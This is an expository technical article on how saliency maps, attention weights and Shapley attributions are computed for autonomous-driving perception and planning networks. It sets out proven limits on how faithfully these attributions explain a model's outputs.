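# Reliability of saliency maps and Shapley attributions as explanations of perception and planning models

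## How saliency maps and Shapley values are computed for driving networks

An attribution assigns each part of a neural network's input a number for its share of responsibility for the network's output. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the attribution as a heatmap over the image and call it a saliency map. Shapley values are attributions from cooperative game theory. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Engineers apply both to the neural networks in autonomous vehicles, which have millions of parameters and contain no readable explanation of why the vehicle braked or failed to brake. How far a heatmap can be trusted as an explanation depends on what its numbers measure, and methods that produce very similar heatmaps can measure quite different things.

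### The networks, their inputs and their outputs

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control, each using the output of the stage before. A perception network takes data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and finds objects, lanes and signals. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with coordinates and a probability for every object class. One-stage detectors such as YOLO compute boxes and classes in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them.

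A trajectory predictor forecasts where other road users will move. In the standard form that *Foresight in Motion* (2025) sets out, it takes a table of past positions, speeds and headings for every road user nearby, together with lane centrelines from a detailed map, but no images. It outputs K possible future paths for one target road user, each with a probability. K is larger than one because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on. Some predictors forecast all road users at once, in which case each of the K outputs is a future for the whole scene, as *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) explains.

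The planner outputs the vehicle's own future path or its control commands. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) examines PlanT 2.0, a planner that takes a list of objects as input and learned to drive by imitating a rule-based expert in 500,000 simulated scenes. It produces one set of points for the route and another for the timing. The route points determine the steering, and only the third and fourth timing points determine the planned speed. The plan therefore consists of several outputs, which have different causes, as discussed below.

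An end-to-end model turns sensor data into a planned trajectory or control commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists camera images, lidar, radar, the vehicle's own state, maps, route commands and natural language among the possible inputs. The paper also cautions against taking the term "end-to-end" too literally. UniAD, one of the best-known end-to-end systems, still has parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but it is end-to-end because its designers organised all of them around the final planning objective. Vision-language-action models, the newest type, take images and text and output actions, often with written reasoning.

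Attribution is most attractive for models with the fewest internal outputs to inspect. In a stack of separate modules, an engineer can often trace a bad manoeuvre to an error such as a missed detection. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) found that this becomes difficult or even impossible when there are few intermediate outputs. Researchers therefore began using heatmaps early. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski and colleagues (2017) highlighted the parts of the road image that most affected the steering angle of PilotNet, a network that steered a test car from a front-facing camera.

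### Reducing a trajectory to one number

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) points out that saliency methods for classifiers can explain only one value at a time. That is enough for a class score or for PilotNet's steering angle, since each is a single number. If a classifier gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.9, a researcher can compute how each pixel affects that score. A detected box, however, has four coordinates besides its class probabilities, and a trajectory of six future positions with two coordinates each has twelve numbers. Each pixel then has twelve separate effects on the trajectory, and these need not agree. For example, the pixels of a parked van might shift the path to the left without changing the speed.

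An attribution explains a single number, so the analyst must first choose which one. It could be the planned speed two seconds ahead or the sideways position at the end of the plan. For a trajectory predictor, it could be the probability of one of the K paths, or the forecast's error against what the road user did, in which case the attribution explains the error rather than the forecast. Each choice gives its own map. For PlanT 2.0, maps of the planned speed and the steering would start from different output points, so a heatmap captioned "what the planner used" would leave out the most important information, which is the output it explains.

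Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, avoid picking out one coordinate. They alter the images from a vehicle's six cameras, run the planner again, and take the straight-line (L2) distance between the new trajectory and the original one:

$$D(\tilde{x}) = \lVert P(\tilde{x}) - P(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $P$ is the planner, $x$ the original input and $\tilde{x}$ the altered one. The method uses this distance to score sets of image patches for sufficiency and necessity. A set is *sufficient* if the plan stays close to the original when only those patches remain, and *necessary* if the plan moves far from the original when they are removed. The method ranks patches by a weighted sum of the two scores.

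The distance is a sensible choice, but it does not record direction, so a patch whose removal makes the vehicle brake harder can score the same as one whose removal makes it accelerate. It also fails for any method that relies on the slope at the original input. The distance is at its minimum of zero there, so its slope is undefined (or zero, for the squared distance), and a plain gradient map would be blank. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because they only remove and restore patches.

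### Gradient methods

From here on, $F(x)$ stands for whichever single number the researcher has chosen. The oldest of the common methods takes its derivative with respect to every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight plainly measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

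$$F(x) \approx w^{T}x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image has three colour channels. One backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, produces the whole map. A bright pixel is one where a small change would alter the output a lot, but the absolute value hides whether the output would go up or down. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method and describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which overstates what the map shows.

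Gradients measure the effect of small changes, so they can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a one-variable function that equals $x$ until $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns $x$ no responsibility, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Driving has many similar situations. If a planner is already braking as hard as it can for a truck ten metres ahead, slightly altering the truck's pixels does not change the planner's output, and the truck may stay dark on the saliency map.

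Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slope along the whole way from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the integral is approximated by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 blends of the two inputs, from all baseline to all real image. In the one-variable example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

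Because of completeness, an integrated gradients map explains the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline because its class score is close to zero, so the map roughly explains the input's score itself. A planner has no such neutral baseline, since it also outputs a trajectory for a black frame, and even a planned speed of zero is a decision to stop. With a black baseline, the heatmap therefore explains the difference between the real plan and the plan for a black frame. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method with certain desirable properties. Others later found counterexamples, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets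 of axioms that each uniquely identify it within a class of attribution methods.

Pixel-level gradients tend to look like noise, and Grad-CAM became popular partly because its maps look like blobs on objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. Such a layer holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM first computes one weight for each feature map $A^k$ by averaging the gradient over its $Z$ cells, and then adds up the feature maps with those weights:

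$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets every negative value to zero. The resulting map has the same resolution as the layer, which is 14 by 14 cells in the original paper's classifiers, and software enlarges it to fit the image. In a driving image, a distant pedestrian can easily be smaller than one cell.

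Selvaraju and colleagues note that $F$ may be any differentiable output, so Grad-CAM can also be applied to a planner. The ReLU makes sense for a class score, where regions that contribute negatively probably belong to other classes. But if $F$ is the planned speed, a pedestrian who makes the vehicle slow down contributes negatively, and the ReLU removes him from the map. Attributing the braking instead, which is $-F$, would show the pedestrian but remove the regions that increase the planned speed.

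### Random masking

All the gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced for image classifiers, needs only the ability to run it. The procedure covers random parts of the image, thousands of times over, and records the output each time. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average output over all the masks $M$ that left it visible:

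$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x \odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda) = 1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{m=1}^{N} F(x \odot M_m)\,M_m(\lambda)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication of the image by the mask, which turns covered pixels black. To make each mask, RISE draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Masking each pixel independently would create speckle, which can make a network's output erratic, and would leave an enormous number of possible masks.

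D-RISE extends the idea to object detectors by reducing the detector's output for each mask to a single number. Petsiuk and colleagues take the box they want to explain as a target. After each masking, they compare the target with every box the detector proposes and score the similarity as a product of up to three terms: the overlap of the two boxes (their intersection divided by their union), the cosine similarity of their class probabilities, and, if the detector computes one, its confidence that the proposed box contains any object. Because the terms are multiplied, a low value in any of them makes the score low. The highest score among the proposals becomes the mask's weight, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the masks.

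An engineer can also choose the target by hand, for example by drawing a box around a pedestrian the detector missed, and compute which parts of the image raise or lower the score of the closest proposal. Gradient methods have no detection to start from in such a case, and missed objects are often the ones an investigator cares about. With 5,000 masks, the method took about 70 seconds an image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card of the time, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow for use on the road. Surprisingly, important regions often lay outside the box, as when ski poles contributed to the detection of skis.

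### Attention weights

Many of the heatmaps in current driving papers show attention weights rather than the output of any of these methods. A transformer, the architecture behind most recent planners, splits its input into tokens, for instance one for each image patch or road user. In every layer, several attention heads mix information between tokens. For each receiving token, a head computes nonnegative weights that sum to one and determine how much information comes from each token. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight heads each, so a single scene produces 64 square tables of weights.

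People plot attention weights because the network already computes them, they look like shares, and they often fall on sensible places. *VLG-Drive* (2026) analyses its planner's attention under the heading "Where the planner reads". A tube around the reference path covers 2.19% of the cells in the model's spatial grid and receives 12.89% of the attention, about six times its share by area. The grid as a whole receives 99.94% of the attention, but this figure is less meaningful than it seems because the grid holds 96.6% of the tokens. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) reports that its planner places more attention on traffic objects than a baseline model does, and takes this as verification that a special training stage gave the planner knowledge of critical objects.

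An attention weight is a mixing proportion inside one layer. A large weight has no effect on the plan if the value it multiplies is close to zero or if later layers cancel its contribution. Information also bypasses the attention heads through direct connections. After a few layers, the token at the position of a lead car contains information from all over the scene, so attention to that token can't be read as attention to that car. The weights also aren't specific to any output, so they are the same whether a researcher wants to explain the speed or the steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that attention does not necessarily reflect the basis for a decision, above all in planners with many components, where it may no longer correspond to the spatial evidence. Attention maps can still be useful, but they need a separate experiment before anyone reads them as attributions.

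### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value starts from a problem of fair division. Several players cooperate and earn something together; how much of it is due to each? The answer needs a value function $v$, which gives the earnings $v(S)$ of every possible group $S$ of players. Lloyd Shapley proposed his solution in 1953 and later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random"; the phrase comes from Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*. For player $i$ among $n$ players in the full set $N$, it is

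$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds by joining the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$, if the players arrive one at a time in a random order.

The formula is well regarded because it has been proved to be the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Sobolev's *Shapley value* gives three. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, and in Sobolev's wording it also implies that a player who never changes anything gets nothing (many textbooks list this separately, as the dummy axiom). Symmetry requires that renaming the players only renames the shares, so two players with interchangeable roles receive equal shares. Linearity requires that when two games are added together, each player's share in the combined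 game is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

For a neural network the players are parts of the input and the earnings are the chosen number $F$. The difficulty is $v(S)$, because a network generally cannot run with half its inputs absent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, answered with SHAP, which defines $v(S)$ as the average output given the known inputs:

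$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(z)\,\big|\,z_S = x_S\big]$$

If the only known input is a lead car twelve metres ahead, $v$ is the planner's average braking over all scenes that contain such a car. The Shapley values then add up to the actual output minus the average output when nothing is known. Lundberg and Lee justify the method by three properties close to Shapley's axioms: the attributions must add up to the output (local accuracy), absent inputs must receive zero (missingness), and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before whatever other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall (consistency). Once the researcher has defined what an absent input means, only the Shapley formula satisfies all three. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value of each input is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

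The true conditional average is hard to compute, so practical versions assume that the inputs are independent or replace missing inputs with their average values. The choice of replacement can change the attributions. An exact calculation also requires evaluating every group of players. Six cameras form only 64 groups, but thirty road users form more than a billion, and pixels form far too many to evaluate. Kernel SHAP, the best-known approximation, runs the model on a sample of groups and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression.

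A small example shows what the numbers mean. A planner sees a lead car, a pedestrian and a billboard. With the car alone it brakes by 2 units. With the pedestrian alone it also brakes by 2, and with both it still brakes by 2, since it brakes for the worst hazard and the two are equally bad. The billboard never changes anything, and with an empty road the planner does not brake. Three players can arrive in six orders:

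| Order of arrival | Car adds | Pedestrian adds | Billboard adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| car, pedestrian, billboard | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| car, billboard, pedestrian | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| pedestrian, car, billboard | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| pedestrian, billboard, car | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| billboard, car, pedestrian | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| billboard, pedestrian, car | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

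The shares add up to the 2 units of braking, with equal shares for the car and the pedestrian and nothing for the billboard, as the axioms require. Without the pedestrian, the vehicle would have braked just as much because of the car, so his value of 1 doesn't mean that his presence added 1 unit of braking in this scene. Removing any other single object wouldn't change the plan either. The value of 1 is an average over situations in which the pedestrian accounts for all the braking and situations, like the actual scene, in which his presence makes no difference.

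Other methods give different values for the same scene. Removing one object at a time gives 0 for the car, the pedestrian and the billboard. Showing one object at a time gives 2 for the car, 2 for the pedestrian and 0 for the billboard. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the car alone is fully sufficient but not at all necessary. If each object is visible half of the time, RISE gives the car and the pedestrian 2 each and the billboard 1.5, because the car or the pedestrian is often visible when the billboard is. A RISE value therefore means little unless it is compared with the rest of the map. All of these results are calculated correctly, but a lawyer who wanted to know whether the pedestrian caused the braking could draw opposite conclusions from them.

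Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree too, although both divide a total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two quantities. Suppose a planned speed is the lower of what the bend allows, 1, and what the traffic allows, 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole planned speed of 1 to the bend, because the bend's limit is the lower one all along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each, because raising either limit alone leaves the planned speed at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

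### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

People call an explanation "good" when it is faithful, stable or plausible, and much confusion about heatmaps comes from conflating these three qualities. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, the random seed changes, or the model is retrained. An explanation can be stable under one of these changes but not another. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

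A planner might learn to slow down whenever the brake lights of the car ahead come on. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the car ahead brakes, the planner brakes too. A heatmap highlighting the pedestrian would be highly plausible, but a faithful one would highlight the brake lights. A safety engineer may find that unsettling, and heatmaps are useful because they can reveal such behaviour. Petsiuk and colleagues made the same argument about RISE with a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a correct map must highlight the road, but a test that compares the map with a human-drawn box around the car will penalise it for doing so. To keep human expectations out of the scoring, they proposed deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add pixels in order of their attributed importance and track the output.

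A model can be trained to produce plausible attention maps. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) compares a driving model with a version trained with an extra penalty that pushed its attention towards relevant objects. In one test scene both models brake correctly for a pedestrian, but only the second produces an attention map that people can read. This difference reflects the penalty and does not by itself show that the pedestrian played a bigger part in the second model's decision to brake than in the first's.

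Stability is the easiest of these qualities to get and the least informative alone. A heatmap that always highlights the lane directly ahead would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Instability can also reflect a real difference between models. If one training run yields a planner that brakes for the lead car and another yields one that brakes for the pedestrian, the two may drive identically in every recorded scene where both hazards occur together, but faithful maps of them must differ. Attributions should not differ, however, between two networks that give the same output for every possible input, even if their internal structures differ. Sundararajan and colleagues make this a requirement and show that some popular methods violate it.

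A heatmap that highlights a billboard looks the same whether the planner depends on the billboard or the attribution method has gone wrong. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) encountered this problem with a driving model whose attention maps mostly gave plausible evidence for slowing, stopping and avoiding obstacles. In some scenes, including a right turn that required looking both ways, the maps missed important cues, and the paper left open whether the driving or the explanation was at fault.

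## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Proofs can separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network it explains, because they can use small models whose behaviour is fully known and whose attributions can be calculated exactly. Since 2022, several researchers have used such models to prove that even correctly calculated attributions can mislead people who read them in natural ways. None of the models in these proofs is a driving model, so applying the results to driving takes some care.

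### Whether a small change would alter the output

An investigator who sees a pedestrian highlighted on a heatmap will probably want to know what the planner would have done if the pedestrian had stood half a metre further left. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer such questions about the model's output near the actual input. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, as already described for Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may be a distribution of inputs, in which case the model's average output over that distribution replaces the single baseline output.

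The second property is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input must receive the attribution it would receive if its own function were the whole model. (Shapley's linearity axiom, which is about adding games together, is a different condition.) Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For SHAP, the proof covers the common version that fills in missing inputs independently of the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expected a similar result for the conditional version but did not prove it. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, Grad-CAM or RISE because they are not complete, but this does not show that they are reliable.

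The theorem also requires two assumptions. The first is that the input in question can vary over some interval around its actual value, and that the baseline sometimes falls outside this interval. This is easy to satisfy, since a black image is far from any daytime road scene. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that behave inside the interval in any of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and that follow straight lines outside it. Networks built from ReLU units compute functions made of linear pieces, so any such network of reasonable size qualifies. Purely linear models do not qualify, and for them these attributions do reveal the model's behaviour.

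Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone carrying out a statistical test. The reader has to choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the planned speed rises when the gap to the lead car grows slightly, or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Flipping a coin achieves ½ for each, and always rejecting the first hypothesis achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The theorem states that no rule based only on the attribution does better:

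$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

The proof uses a model in which only one input has any effect. By linearity and completeness, that input's attribution is the output at its actual value minus the average output over the baseline. The model can behave in any way inside the interval, and outside it follows a straight line with an adjustable slope. Because the baseline sometimes falls outside the interval, changing the slope changes the average output, and the right slope makes the attribution equal to any chosen number. One model can therefore rise near the input and another fall, with both having an attribution of zero. A rule that uses only the attribution must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both models, so its specificity is at most $1-p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$.

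A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Suppose the input is the lead car's speed relative to its usual value, and the output is the planner's change in acceleration. The actual input is 0, and the baseline is −1 or 1 with equal chance. The first model is

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} -1 - x & \text{if } -1 \le x < -\tfrac12 \\ x & \text{if } -\tfrac12 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 1 - x & \text{if } \tfrac12 < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

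The second model is $-f$, and the third outputs 0 everywhere. All three output 0 at −1, 0 and 1, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each an attribution of 0 − ½(0 + 0) = 0. Yet if the lead car went slightly faster, the first planner would accelerate, the second would brake and the third would do nothing. The plain gradient distinguishes them, since it is 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the third.

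Conversely, if the first model's outputs at −1 and 1 change from 0 to −1, its attribution rises from 0 to 1, although its behaviour near the actual input stays the same. An attribution of zero therefore does not mean that the input is unimportant nearby, and a positive one does not mean that increasing the input would increase the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers drew this kind of conclusion, interpreting Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

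These models are contrived, and the theorem is about worst cases. The usual reading may be right for the network a user has, and training does not select for misleading attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The actual input is 1, and the baseline has a mean of 0 and an average value of $x^n$ between ½ and 1. The model is rising at the input whenever $a$ is greater than $1/n$, which is at most ½, but the attribution is positive only when $a$ exceeds a threshold that is always above 2. When $a$ is between ½ and 2, which has a probability of about 29%, the attribution is negative while the model is rising, so reading the direction of the effect from the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

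They also tested trained networks on five standard tabular datasets (such as credit applications and the chemistry of wines) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and took 20 test examples. They moved one input at a time up and down by up to 10% of its range, recorded the effect on the output, and checked whether the attribution predicted it. In the recourse task, the attribution had to predict whether increasing the input would raise the output. In the spurious-feature task, it had to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

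SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better than guessing, but not reliably. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so the slope at one point describes their behaviour over a wider range.

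The image result is discouraging for camera-based planners, but the test demanded more than ordinary use of a heatmap does. It treated each pixel as a separate input and sampled ten pixels for each test, whereas people look at whole regions, although the theorem does extend to groups of inputs. The networks were also small classifiers. A planner such as PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects, which is more like a table than an image. But it is a large transformer, and it is hard to say which of the two results would carry over to it.

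The theorem limits only what can be learned from the attribution, so anyone who can run the model can still learn more by testing it directly. Suppose the model's output changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in the input, and an engineer wants to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range. A random check within the range then misses the effect at most 80% of the time, and a dozen independent checks all miss it at most about 7% of the time. The number of checks needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten pixels and the same tolerances, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. That is four times as many runs as D-RISE used for one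 heatmap. An investigator with a specific question about a pedestrian's position would need far fewer, since they could move the pedestrian in a simulator and run the planner again.

### Inputs that make no difference in the case at hand

The theorem above leaves largely open whether attributions at least rank the inputs sensibly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that Shapley values do not rank them sensibly. They study classifiers with so few yes-or-no inputs that they can calculate every Shapley value exactly, so the errors they find do not come from approximation.

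Their standard of comparison comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. Removing any input from the set must break this guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

Their example has four binary inputs. The output is 1 if the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For illustration, this could be a sensor-fault warning. The first input records whether the vehicle is parked, and the others record whether the camera, radar and lidar detect an obstacle. The warning comes on when the vehicle is not parked and exactly one sensor detects an obstacle.

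Now take a moving vehicle whose sensors all detect nothing. There is no warning, and there would be none if the vehicle were parked, so the first input is irrelevant. Each sensor is relevant, because a detection by any one of them would have set off the warning. With all 16 combinations of inputs equally likely, the exact Shapley values are:

| Input | Would changing it alone change the output? | Shapley value |
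|---|---|---|
| Vehicle is moving | No | 0.1719 |
| Camera detects nothing | Yes | −0.1198 |
| Radar detects nothing | Yes | −0.1198 |
| Lidar detects nothing | Yes | −0.1198 |

The only irrelevant input has the largest value. The calculation is correct, and the values add up as they should to −3/16, the output (0) minus the average output (3/16). Shapley's axioms guarantee a value of zero only to an input that never changes the output, like the billboard in the braking example. Whether the vehicle is moving strongly affects the output when one sensor detects an obstacle, and the Shapley value averages over such situations even though the actual one is different.

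Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. For 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant input had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one in at least one case, and for 1.9%, an irrelevant input had the largest of all in at least one case. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because each function has 16 cases, one for each combination of input values, and a single bad case is enough for the function to count. In their totals across all functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and ranked first in about 0.16%. Most of these functions are also arbitrary tables of zeros and ones that nobody would train a network to compute.

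A defender of Shapley values could argue from the signs in the table that the positive value for "moving" counts towards a warning, so perhaps only the negative values explain why no warning came on. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because the first input neither produced the output of 0 nor could have changed it. They are right about this case, but moving vehicles do produce more warnings than parked ones, and the value of 0.1719 reflects that. The disagreement is over what "important" should mean. A Shapley value measures an average effect, which may not be what someone investigating a single event wants to know.

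*Explainability is Not a Game*, a revised version of the paper for *Communications of the ACM*, has a starker example. A model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. It always predicts one for honours students. For other students, the prediction depends on the field of study and on whether the student comes from a city, and it is never one. The prediction of one for an honours student from a city who studies science therefore depends entirely on honours status. Yet the model's predictions for the other students can be chosen so that the Shapley value of honours status is exactly 0, because its positive and negative contributions in different coalitions cancel out, while the field of study has a value of −½.

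Several follow-up papers by the same group try to rule out objections to the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a general method for constructing counterexamples. For every even number of inputs from four upwards, there is a function in which an irrelevant input has a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant input has a value of zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers whether the result depends on how an explanation is defined. It shows that an input that is irrelevant under the original definition remains irrelevant if only the explanations with the fewest inputs count. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

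A separate problem is that practical software only approximates Shapley values. In experiments for *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared exact values with the output of the SHAP software. They later summarised the results as showing little or no correlation between the two.

The most developed reply comes from the critics themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function, which makes the scores a version of the Shapley–Shubik index, a measure of voting power. A group of inputs "wins" if fixing its members guarantees the output, and an input's score is the share of all possible orderings in which adding it turns a losing group into a winning one. In the warning example, a group wins only if it contains all three sensors, so each sensor scores ⅓ and the vehicle's movement scores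 0. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise argue that the flaws are no reason to abandon Shapley values, since a new definition of the scores avoids them. However, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still call the standard version a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

Shapley's axioms, which people often cite in favour of SHAP, do not protect against a fault in the value function, because they apply only once $v(S)$ is given.

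The repair would be difficult to apply to a planner. A planned trajectory is a list of continuous numbers, and nearly every pixel can change the last decimal place of at least one of them, so nearly every pixel would count as relevant. An engineer would first have to choose a tolerance, such as ten centimetres, within which two plans count as the same. The guarantee must also hold for every possible setting of the other inputs, including images that no camera would record. Logical proofs of this kind also require a lot of computation, as Marques-Silva and Huang acknowledge. The repaired scores are not yet practical for a network with millions of parameters.

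### Correlated inputs and retraining

Everything so far concerns one fixed model. Engineers retrain driving networks often, and they would like the explanation to survive if the behaviour does. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is impossible under fairly common conditions. (Their introduction describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.)

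Two models can behave almost identically while relying on different inputs if those inputs nearly always occur together. When the car ahead brakes, its brake lights come on and the gap starts to close, so one training run may produce a planner that relies mainly on the lights, and another run a planner that relies mainly on the gap. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Formally, for any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ such that $j$ has the larger attribution in $f$ and $k$ has the larger attribution in $f'$.

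Caraker and colleagues want a ranking of the inputs to meet three conditions:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here does not mean that the attributions add up to the output. "Faithful" is also much weaker than usual, because it only requires the ranking to agree with the attribution numbers, whether or not those numbers match what the model depends on.

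The proof is short. Suppose a ranking meets all three conditions. Because it is complete, it must place one of the two inputs higher, say the brake lights. Because it is stable, it must do so for every model. But under the Rashomon property, some model gives the gap the larger attribution, and to be faithful to that model the ranking must place the gap higher, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues checked the argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and it needs no axioms beyond the Rashomon property.

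The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the Rashomon property, so the result applies only to models that have this property. Caraker and colleagues argue that the property is inevitable when training is random and treats the inputs symmetrically, and the inputs are correlated and interchangeable in the data. Their argument requires that two inputs almost never receive exactly equal attributions, and they acknowledge that their proof of this step is informal. Interchangeability is also a strong requirement. Brake lights and a closing gap are correlated but not interchangeable, since drivers sometimes touch the brakes without slowing down much. If one input is clearly more useful than the other, every training run may rank them the same way.

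How much more useful it has to be is unclear, because two of the paper's tables conflict. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, one table gives a reversal rate of 48% and the other gives zero.

The paper's more precise predictions need further axioms. For gradient-boosted decision trees, a common type of model for tables, it derives that the dominant input's attribution is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This assumes that attributions are proportional to the number of times the trees use an input, and that those numbers follow particular formulas. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio was 1.90 for trees six levels deep and 1.30 for trees three levels deep, so the formula is a rough guide at best. There is no formula for neural networks, and only the basic theorem is useful for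 driving models.

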